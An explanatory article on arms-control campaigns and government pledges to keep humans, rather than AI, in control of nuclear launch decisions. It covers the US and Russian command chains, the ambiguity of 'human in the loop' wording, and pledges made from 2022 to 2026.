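# Campaigns to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions

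## How a nuclear launch is ordered and where AI could enter

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in each of them only a few people can order their use. Several arms-control organisations are campaigning to keep this decision in human hands as armed forces adopt artificial intelligence. They include the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Arms Control Association, both in Washington, and the European Leadership Network in London. Their basic request is that every nuclear-armed state publicly promise that people, not AI, will decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

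Governments have partly met the demand for human control of nuclear launch decisions. The United States, the United Kingdom and France jointly promised in 2022 to maintain it, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed it when they met in November 2024. By July 2026, the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* listed similar statements from the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and from India and Pakistan.

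People disagree about how much such a promise is worth. Some campaigners want it from every nuclear power, along with a national review of each state's safeguards. Others want limits on what AI may do inside nuclear command, or binding law and eventually the abolition of nuclear weapons. Many officers and officials think the military can manage AI without outside rules. Much of the disagreement is about the minutes before anyone gives an order.

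### The American sequence

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state receives warning of attack, consults, and sends orders to its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the American version has 250 systems, spread across the ground, the air and space. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising them between 2025 and 2034. The question of AI has come up now partly because engineers are replacing much of this equipment anyway.

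If Russia launched a missile from a silo, American infrared satellites would detect the launch, and ground radars would detect the missile later in its flight. US procedure calls for both, a check known officially as "dual phenomenology", because a fault that affects an infrared sensor is unlikely to affect a radar at the same moment. Officers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, would then alert the president. All of this has to happen in "a matter of minutes", according to *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis by Dumbacher, a former US official who worked on the Biden–Xi affirmation.

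The president next joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, describes the options. According to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the launch system, this briefing may shrink to 30 seconds in some high-threat situations, and the president may then have six minutes or less to decide (*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, 2018). When North Korean and other missile launches triggered such conferences in the decade before Blair wrote, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined.

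A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a satchel with the war plans and a one-page picture of the main options. The president can pick a prepared plan or, if time allows, ask Strategic Command to draw up another. The president doesn't need anyone's agreement to order a launch. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, though officers may question its legality and try to change the president's mind.

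The president takes a few seconds to prove their identity by reading out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon's war room then takes a couple of minutes to format and transmit the order. The message, which is shorter than a tweet, gives the war plan, the start time and the code that unlocks the weapons. It also includes an authentication code that the launch crews compare with codes in their own safe. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes the sequence for an older missile, the Minuteman II: an alarm, a coded message over the loudspeakers, a check that the message is genuine, and then a small red steel safe above the deputy commander's panel. Blair estimates that today's Minuteman crews could finish their checklist in little more than a minute, and as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order.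 Submarines would need about 15 minutes. A cancellation from Strategic Command at that stage would almost certainly arrive too late.

### Why there are so few minutes

A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to the American coast takes about 15. These flight times limit the time for a decision because the United States keeps the option of launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before it lands. Silos are fixed targets, and the command system is also vulnerable. If the president wants to fire the silo-based missiles before they are destroyed, everything from the first infrared signal to the last launch has to happen during the enemy missile's flight. Launching the missiles takes five minutes, so a 15-minute flight leaves ten for detection, assessment, the conference, the briefing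 and the decision. Even for the longer flight, the Congressional Research Service reports estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and choose.

No law or physical constraint requires a president to use that option. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and could retaliate days later, and the Biden administration stated in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. Defenders of the present arrangement cite these points, arguing that a president who can launch promptly can also choose to wait, and that a president would be unlikely to interpret ambiguous data as an all-out attack.

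Blair replied that the choice to wait exists mostly in theory. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that the military had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process" toward launching before the first warhead arrived. Officers called this pressure "jamming", and Blair reported that exercises still featured it in 2018. Blair was not neutral, since he wanted to scrap the silo-based missiles, but Butler had run the forces in question. Both accounts can be true, because a president can be free to wait even when the procedure pushes toward launching. The shortage of time makes AI software that saves minutes attractive, but it also leaves a president very little time to question the software's output.

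### Russia, Perimeter and the others

Russia's system broadly resembles the American one. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes a computerised command network called Kazbek with three portable terminals, the Russian "briefcases". The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff hold one each, and the missile forces need a code from at least two of them. Russian leaders also face similar time pressure. When a rocket launch set off the briefcases in 1995, they had roughly ten minutes to decide, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*.

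*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records the older Soviet timings, which come from American researchers' 1992 interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general. According to him, satellites detected an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but the Soviet side did not treat it as confirmed until radar had the trajectory, about 14 minutes before impact. The leaders could then take more than ten minutes to decide, because the order needed only 13 seconds to reach every launch site in the country.

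The Soviet Union went further than the United States in automating the warning itself. The designers of the Soviet early-warning system planned a visual channel through which an operator would help judge what the satellites detected, but later dropped it. According to Ryabikhin, they argued that highly qualified people had written the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and was subject to emotion. The system therefore raises the threat level automatically. The operator reports over a separate channel that a warning has gone out, and can argue that it is an error.

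Russia also has Perimeter, which Western writers usually call the Dead Hand. It is meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack has destroyed the leadership and the normal command links. Special rockets in flight would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Its degree of automation is much less certain. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, describe it as a system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. Korobushin also told his interviewers that sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it without anyone pushing a button, although it stayed switched off except in a crisis.

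Nine months later the same research team interviewed Viktor Surikov, a missile designer. Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and his superiors had approved it, but the head of the General Staff had then rejected it and it was never built. Hines and colleagues noted that, according to Surikov, Korobushin was the adviser who talked the General Staff out of it.

Valery Yarynich, who helped to develop Perimeter, later gave an account that lies between these two. Once a senior official has switched the system on, it looks for signs of nuclear explosions and checks whether the General Staff is still in contact. If contact has been lost, it passes the authority to launch to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, who make the final decision. This is probably the best available account, but Russia has never published the details. Ryabikhin also repeats unconfirmed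 reports that AI software is at the centre of the system.

Other states have less need to launch quickly. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and France keeps most of its own there, so neither has silo-based missiles to launch before an attack destroys them. China officially promises not to use nuclear weapons first. As of 2019, only Russia and the United States had full-scale early-warning systems, though the other nuclear states were working on theirs. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that Chinese writers use "NC3" mainly for the software of command systems, while the American term covers the whole infrastructure. Two governments could therefore promise human control of NC3 and mean different things by it.

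### What "AI" and "in the loop" mean here

Some of what people now call AI has been part of nuclear command for decades. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) separates this older kind from the newer ones because their risks differ.

Rule-based software follows instructions written by a programmer, such as to raise an alarm when a signal has certain features. It works well in situations the programmer foresaw but poorly in others. During the Cold War, it helped with launch logistics, missile guidance and early warning.

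A machine-learning classifier learns from examples instead of following such a list of rules. Engineers give it many examples labeled with the right answers, and it picks up statistical patterns that let it label new cases, for instance as "missile plume" or "sunlight on cloud". It needs good examples, but there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from and no large missile attacks.

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are trained on enormous quantities of text. They can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans on almost any subject, but they can also produce false statements that sound confident, and even their makers cannot fully trace how they produce a given answer. An AI agent is usually a language model that is given a goal and tools and carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching databases, running programs and sending messages. Decision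 support is software that sorts data, assesses a threat or proposes options for a person who then decides. A language model that drafts a list of options is decision support, but an agent with access to the right networks could also act on the list.

The terms *in*, *on* and *out of the loop* come from the debate over autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises it; the Pentagon's 2012 definition requires a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person can step in to stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without authorisation and nobody can stop it. A country can have more than one of these arrangements at once. In Russia, the warning officer who can only object after the alarm has gone out is on the loop at best, while the president, who must send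 a code, is in it.

### Where AI could enter

There is very little official information about AI in this chain. In February 2025 Saltini could find no official source that tied AI specifically to a nuclear role, even in the United States, the most open of the nuclear powers. Since then, the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission and help it to interpret "vast data streams". *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, quotes this testimony. The commander did not say which data the command interprets this way, or whether the results reach the officers who assess an attack, and Strategic Command also has non-nuclear duties.

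The table follows the chain from the first signal to the launch.

| Point of entry | What AI might do there | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Filter radar and satellite signals; spot launch preparations in images | Confirmed for rule-based software; Dumbacher thinks newer AI likely |
| Fusion of intelligence | Merge many sources into one picture | Strategic Command confirms AI data analysis in general terms; Dumbacher thinks a role in nuclear systems likely |
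| Threat assessment | Judge whether an attack is real, and of what type | Hypothetical for machine learning |
| War planning and targeting | Match weapons to targets; revise plans as targets move | Confirmed for rule-based launch logistics and missile guidance; Dumbacher thinks newer AI likely in planning; Kimball treats AI targeting as a possibility |
| Option menus | Draft or rank responses for the president | Hypothetical; Kimball reports that some advocates favour it |
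| Communications | Speed up data sharing with allies; check that a message is genuine | A former Strategic Command chief named data sharing as a potential use; the rest is hypothetical |
| The launch order | Give or carry out the order with no person involved | No government says it does this; rumour only for Perimeter |

Dumbacher worked on the policy inside government, so these guesses deserve some weight. They are also modest. Dumbacher's view is that most of the American modernisation replaces analogue equipment with digital and adds no machine learning.

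The table leaves out systems outside nuclear command that feed into it. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) includes conventional weapons among them, because AI that helps conventional missiles find mobile nuclear launchers could lead the launchers' owner to fire early. A state could have this problem even if its NC3 contained no machine learning.

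A rule that AI must never "press the button" applies to the bottom row of the table. Congress came close to this rule in its defence law for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Under such a rule, a classifier could still flag a launch, a second program could merge the intelligence and rate an attack as highly likely, and a language model could draft three responses and list one first. The president, with six minutes to decide, could read the page, pick the first option and read out the code on the biscuit. Officers would then transmit the order and crews would turn their keys. This would comply with the rule because humans made the decision and carried it out.

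## What nuclear-armed governments have promised

A human-control pledge is a state's public promise that people will keep control over the use of its nuclear weapons. A narrow pledge covers only the decision to use the weapons, while a broad one also covers the work that informs the decision and the work that carries it out. A president who picked the first option on a page drafted by a language model would keep a narrow pledge but arguably break a broad one. Almost all of these pledges are political statements with no legal force, and governments have never agreed on what "human control" means.

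The table lists the main pledges by date. Most of the wording comes from the Arms Control Association, which has collected these statements by country.

| State | Date | Words | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Control by political leaders; leaves room for AI in nuclear systems |
| United States, United Kingdom, France | July 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Broad |
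| United States | October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same actions | Broad; adds decisions to end nuclear use |
| United States, United Kingdom, France, Pakistan and others | September 2024 | The 2022 clause, introduced as "especially crucial" | Broad |
| United States, China | November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Narrow |
| United States (Congress) | December 2024 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision | Execution only |
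| Pakistan | 2025 | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Narrow |
| China | November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general; no nuclear clause |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Narrow, though "decisions" is plural |
| United States | May 2026 | A human "in the loop", "in all cases", for informing and executing decisions | Broad |
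| France | 2026 | Refers back to the 2022 clause | Broad |
| Russia | 2026 | Human judgment has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| United States, China | November 2026 | No "major military operation" without a human, in a US official's account | Major military action; no mention of nuclear weapons |

### The first official texts

An early proposal came from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In early 2021 the commission recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted Washington to hold separate talks with Russia and China about how AI might affect stability in a crisis. The proposed wording is narrow because it covers only authorisation, so a president who ordered a launch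 would satisfy it even if software had produced the briefing.

Britain followed in the defence AI strategy it published in June 2022. The government promised that political leaders would keep control of British nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and strongly encouraged other nuclear states to promise the same. It therefore kept open the option of putting AI into those systems, and its promise covers political leaders' control of the weapons but not the officers who interpret radar tracks.

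### The joint paper of 2022

A few weeks later Britain joined France and the United States in making a considerably broader promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a three-page working paper dated 29 July. The three governments submitted it to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which met in New York from 1 to 26 August. The title page refers to the "2020 Review Conference" because the pandemic had delayed the meeting by two years. That may be why later accounts disagree about where and when the governments made the promise.

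France, the United Kingdom and the United States presented the working paper as a follow-up to a joint statement from January 2022, in which the leaders of all five nuclear powers in the NPT declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The working paper condemns the invasion and calls on Russia to stop its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric", so Russia could hardly have joined it. China didn't join either.

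The three governments promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. This was the seventh of nine measures for reducing nuclear risk that they suggested the conference might endorse. The conference ended without an agreed final document, so the promise still came only from the three governments.

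Two other measures on the list are closely related to this one. The three governments committed to "persistent positive control" over their weapons, to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. They also promised procedures that would give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". For the United States, the second promise is hard to reconcile with Blair's estimate that a president may have six minutes or less to decide.

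The paper never mentions artificial intelligence. As written, the promise covers any automation, including the rule-based software that has helped with early warning since the Cold War. The three governments also described the promise as "consistent with long-standing policy", so in their view they were writing down what they already did. They did not indicate that any existing system would have to change.

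### What the broad wording adds

In the American launch sequence, the narrow wording covers only the president's decision. The broad wording also covers informing that decision, from the first satellite signal to the president's briefing, and executing it, from formatting the order to turning the keys.

In the case of the president with a machine-written page and six minutes to decide, the government would have kept its promise under the narrow wording, since the president made the choice. Under the broad wording, people would also have to control the classifier that raised the alarm, the program that rated the attack as highly likely and the language model that ranked one response first. If the output of all three had reached the president unchecked, the government would have broken its promise, assuming that these steps count as "critical".

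The narrow and broad wordings also differ on automatic retaliation. Suppose a leader in a crisis switches on a system that will launch nuclear weapons by itself if the capital is destroyed. The leader could argue that a human decided to use the weapons, only in advance and with a condition attached. The broad wording excludes this argument because people would have no control over the execution, but the narrow wording doesn't clearly exclude it.

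Even the broad wording doesn't ban AI from any of these steps. An officer who compares a classifier's alarm with radar data before passing it on would probably satisfy the clause. An officer who has no time to check the alarm and passes it on anyway is certainly involved, but probably not in control. The three governments promised both "control" and "involvement" without defining either.

The three governments also left "critical" undefined, so each can decide which actions it covers. Software that sorts intelligence for weeks before a crisis may shape what a president believes about the enemy's intentions, yet a government could plausibly decide that the term doesn't cover it. The phrase "long-standing policy" suggests a fairly loose reading, because computers were filtering early-warning signals long before 2022 and the governments can't have meant that a person must handle every signal.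 They more likely meant that people must check the results at important points, but they haven't said which points.

The broad wording is still more useful to anyone who wants to question a government. It lets a legislator ask who checks the alarm, what else that person can see and how much time they have. Under the narrow wording, they can ask only who gives the order, which the nuclear powers can already answer.

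### Later uses of the 2022 clause

In October 2022, the Biden administration put a version of the clause into its Nuclear Posture Review, the periodic statement of American nuclear policy, with two changes. First, it replaced the joint paper's "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop". The Pentagon defines "in the loop" in terms of authorising targets, so the phrase is firmer for a weapon but harder to apply to a warning system, which doesn't select targets. Second, it extended the promise to presidential decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it. This formally closes a gap in the joint paper, since software that could keep a nuclear war going would be about as dangerous as software that could start one.

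In February 2023 the State Department tried to turn the clause into a wider norm. It included almost the same sentence as the 2022 paper in the first draft of its political declaration on the military use of AI, which it wrote for other governments to endorse. The version it opened for endorsement that November omitted the sentence. The department may have dropped it because most of the states it hoped to recruit have no nuclear weapons and could not have carried out such a commitment, though that is a guess. The deletion left the American promises of 2022 in force.

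The clause reappeared in September 2024 in the "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding document that about 60 countries endorsed at a summit in South Korea on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). They agreed that it is "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in the actions that the 2022 paper covers. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint. That made Pakistan the first nuclear-armed state outside the original three to support the broad wording. China declined to endorse the Blueprint.

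### Biden and Xi in Lima

Two months later China accepted a narrower text. Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, about two months before Biden left office. According to the White House summary, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary contained the same commitment, which is significant because governments often publish quite different accounts of the same conversation.

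The sentence appears in a paragraph about AI, though it doesn't mention AI. In the next sentence, the two leaders stressed that they should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". They were therefore fairly definite about the nuclear decision and much looser about other military uses of AI, which would have to include early warning, intelligence and targeting.

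Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the statement's purpose to reporters the same day (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He called it the first such statement by the two countries and said "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". Asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He saw a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

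By this account, the affirmation was mainly a diplomatic step, because as far as Sullivan knew, neither side was about to do what it promised not to do. It is therefore weak evidence that either government gave up a plan, and better evidence that the two could agree on a sentence about nuclear weapons when they agreed on little else in that area. China had held one meeting with the United States on nuclear arms control, in November 2023, and then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

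Reporters also asked why China had accepted this text after refusing the one from South Korea. One of them described the South Korean text as ruling out the use of AI in nuclear launches, but it requires human control without prohibiting AI. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese government and said only that there had been no such agreement when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, a year earlier, and that there was one now. The public record doesn't establish China's reason. China may have objected to the words "informing and executing", which would cover its early-warning and command systems. It may also have preferred a statement between two presidents to a text that other countries had drafted.

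Biden and Xi didn't define control or specify whether an order given in advance counts as a decision. They also didn't set a timetable for further talks or a way to check compliance. Sullivan told reporters that he was not predicting further steps and that China would have to decide whether it wanted any. He answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked if he had any assurance that Donald Trump, then the president-elect, would carry the agreement forward.

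### What Congress did

Members of Congress had already tried to put a limit into law. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on any autonomous weapons system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for one, without "meaningful human control". The bill therefore covered decisions made before launch as well as the launch itself, and its funding ban would have given it some force. It lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended without passing it.

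Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 became law in December 2024. It sets out the policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the 2022 paper, the section mentions AI explicitly, and it is the only one of these texts that is part of a statute. But it covers less than the executive branch had already promised, because it applies to carrying out an order and not to the information behind it. The word "should" also makes it weaker than a ban on spending.

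### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

Russia has addressed the subject mostly in its own statements. Responding to a UN resolution on military AI, it described human control over weapons with AI as "an important constraint" and said the human decision-maker bears responsibility for any use of force. In the same comments, it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that the term has no clear definition in international law. It raised the same objection to "predictability", "explainability" and several similar terms. Russia is right about the definitions, but its position accepts human control as a principle while rejecting most of the words that other governments might use to make it specific.

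Russia came closer to a nuclear pledge in its national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference. It stated, in an unofficial translation, that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. This describes a practice without promising to continue it, though Russia added that it ensures this "on an ongoing basis". The statement is broad but doesn't distinguish between warning, decision and execution.

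Perimeter is the obvious test of the Russian statement. If Yarynich was right about the officers in the bunker, people do play a decisive role, even after the leadership is dead. Korobushin's account of an automatic trigger would be much harder to reconcile with the statement.

China's next formal text after Lima was a white paper on arms control in November 2025. It calls for human beings to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control, so as to prevent unauthorised actions. This language is general enough that it could cover a drone or a missile silo, and it adds nothing on who informs a nuclear decision. The sentence from Lima is still the most specific statement China has endorsed on nuclear weapons and AI.

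In February 2026, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". His "will" is firmer than the "need" that Biden and Xi had affirmed. The plural "decisions" might also cover choices short of use, such as moving weapons to a higher state of alert, though the sentence does not confirm this.

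Pakistan's position is less direct. Its response to the same UN resolution that Russia commented on noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use, a phrase Russia wants to keep out of international agreements. Pakistan supported the principle and urged all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. In NPT usage that term refers to the five recognised powers, which do not include Pakistan, so on a strict reading it was recommending a pledge to others. Its endorsement the year before of the South Korean text, which contains the broad wording, is better evidence of its own position.

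The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea, the only two nuclear-armed states missing from its collection. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could not easily make a promise about how it would launch them. North Korea could more easily make such a promise, but its 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't specify whether people or machines would carry this out, and it may only mean that officers already have their orders. Still, of the nine nuclear-armed states, North Korea has the published law that comes closest to the arrangement the pledges are supposed to exclude.

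### The American promise under Trump

Sullivan had no assurance that the next administration would keep the American promise, but the Trump administration did. In its national report for the 2026 NPT Review Conference, published in May, it committed the United States to "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop'" for informing and executing presidential decisions to begin or end nuclear use. France's national report referred to the 2022 commitment.

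The new American sentence adds "in all cases" to the wording of the 2022 posture review and drops "all actions critical to". The change may strengthen the commitment, because the government can no longer exclude inconvenient steps by saying they aren't "critical". It may also weaken it, because the old text required a person for every critical action, while a single person somewhere in the process of informing the president might satisfy the new one. The administration probably meant to restate existing policy, and the Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation. The broad wording has survived a change of party in Washington, which is some evidence that it reflects more than one administration's preferences.

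### Trump and Xi in 2026

The newest statements come from two meetings between Trump and Xi. The first was Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. At the White House, Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI development "is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's post earlier that day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which suggested that he still opposed new limits.

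The two governments agreed on procedures but made no joint pledge about human control. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same, except that it uses "super intelligence" in place of "AI", a term Trump dislikes. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthrough in the summit but reported analysts' view that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. An incident channel could be useful in a nuclear crisis if, for example, one side's software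 malfunctioned and the other side noticed, but neither government has said the channel would cover nuclear systems.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange in the AI dialogue was due by November. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence) and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he described the understanding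 as an agreement that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved".

This understanding would also apply to a conventional missile strike or an invasion. It is looser than any of the earlier pledges because it requires only that a human be "involved", while the 2022 paper also required human control. Bessent assumed in his first sentence that AI would be making military decisions, with people somewhere in the process. Nobody has defined a "major" action, but launching a nuclear weapon would surely be one. The understanding therefore implicitly covers nuclear use, though Bessent didn't mention nuclear weapons.

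The Chinese accounts don't confirm Bessent's version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is Xi's own appeal rather than an agreement between the two leaders, and it concerns AI in general. The agency's longer report in Chinese, Yang and Wang's *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump* (2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with energy and farm products, as an area for closer cooperation. Neither account mentions military decisions or nuclear weapons. At the end of November, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

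Both governments had published the commitment they made in Lima. After Shenzhen, the public evidence for an agreement was a television interview with Bessent, whose department doesn't run the armed forces. Something along these lines probably did come up, since he had just returned from the meeting and had no obvious reason to invent the point, and Xi's remarks are compatible with it. But without an agreed text, China or another American official could later dispute the terms.

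Nuclear weapons did come up in Shenzhen, at a separate meeting where Vladimir Putin joined the Chinese and U.S. presidents. Their joint *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and announces a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it doesn't mention AI or human control. Liang pointed out in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) that it also sets out no steps for managing those risks. However, Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts in their arsenals.

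As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association had found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice. The three presidents have now announced a dialogue, and Washington and Beijing have a second one on AI. Officials could raise human control of nuclear weapons in either, but they have not publicly put it on the agenda. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

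## The case for a shared promise and national safety reviews

Campaigners at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the European Leadership Network (ELN) focus on steps that nuclear-armed states might accept now. Seven of these states have already made some statement about human control, but none shows any sign of letting a rival inspect its command software. The campaigners therefore want each state to pledge to keep humans in control of launch decisions and to review its own safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since it can do both without anyone else's cooperation.

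Many of these campaigners once helped run the arsenals. Sam Nunn, a former US senator, co-founded NTI and co-chairs it with Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary. Its president is Christine Wormuth, a former secretary of the Army. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) describes ELN as a network of more than 450 "past, present and future European leaders". Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, chairs ELN's board and is also NTI's vice chair, so agreement between the two organisations shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

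The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, an American charity, paid for ELN's work on safety reviews. The US State Department funded a 2023 ELN study on AI, and the German foreign ministry funded another in 2024. An organisation that needs governments for access and part of its money has some reason to ask for things that governments can grant, though this doesn't discredit the research.

NTI began working on AI through its work on hacking, after two reports on cyber threats to nuclear weapons and on the digital equipment replacing older American systems. It published a full study of AI in August 2021, and ELN followed in November 2023.

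### Ranking the uses of AI

Hruby and Miller wrote the NTI study, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Jill Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and became the Energy Department's head of nuclear security around the time the study came out. She and Miller collected public information on AI in nuclear systems and imagined how states might use it over the next ten years. They then judged each use by its benefit, its risk and its effect on strategic stability, which is roughly whether it would make anyone more likely to strike first. By their own account, most of the uses were hypothetical, so the ranking reflects expert judgement rather than measurement.

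They rated AI in communications best and automatic retaliation worst. Software that detects intruders or reroutes messages around damaged links would help a command system survive an attack, which gives leaders less reason to hurry. They also recommended a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons, such as a drone that chooses its own route and target, because an enemy couldn't predict what one would do and might assume the worst.

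Early warning and decision support fell in between, though the study isn't quite consistent. Its summary rates AI decision support as "relatively low risk" and probably stabilising, but its final comparison puts it among the uses whose risks need close attention. Part of the difficulty is that real examples are scarce, so engineers would have to supplement them with simulated data.

Hruby and Miller expected AI to enter nuclear systems anyway, so they recommended research on making it safe, international talks, and public statements by nuclear-armed states. They offered three examples of such statements:

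- Humans will always authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
- The state will not develop fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems.
- AI decision-support software will always offer a non-nuclear response alongside the nuclear ones.

Governments have since promised something close to the first proposal. None of their main pledges resembles the last, the only one of the three that concerns the page of options a president would read. That proposal would at least guarantee the president an alternative to nuclear use, but it would not ensure that the page displayed the alternative prominently.

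The study also records that General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US military's Northern Command, told Congress in February 2020 that people should be on the loop rather than in it when machines detect nuclear missiles. His reason was speed. The broad wording that the United States adopted two years later would at least complicate that plan.

### What the five powers have in common

Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, asked how the five nuclear powers in the NPT (the P5) saw the same questions. ELN commissioned outside experts to survey the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature, and Saltini surveyed the American literature. ELN then held two workshops. At the second, experts from all five countries played two tabletop exercises in which they believed an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command or was using AI-enhanced tools.

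Saltini found that all five states wanted to use AI for early warning, intelligence, communications and decision support. All five also seemed to reject full automation of nuclear decisions, but it was unclear how far they agreed on what a "human in the loop" meant. American, British and French officials had said the most about this. Russian experts discussed using AI for the "semi-automatic" transmission of launch orders, which only a broad pledge would cover.

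China had no official position on AI and nuclear weapons, so Saltini described an informal consensus among Chinese scholars, policy experts and some military officers that humans should keep the final say. Xi endorsed almost exactly that a year later in Lima. This supports Saltini's use of unofficial literature, which gave a fair idea of what the government would accept.

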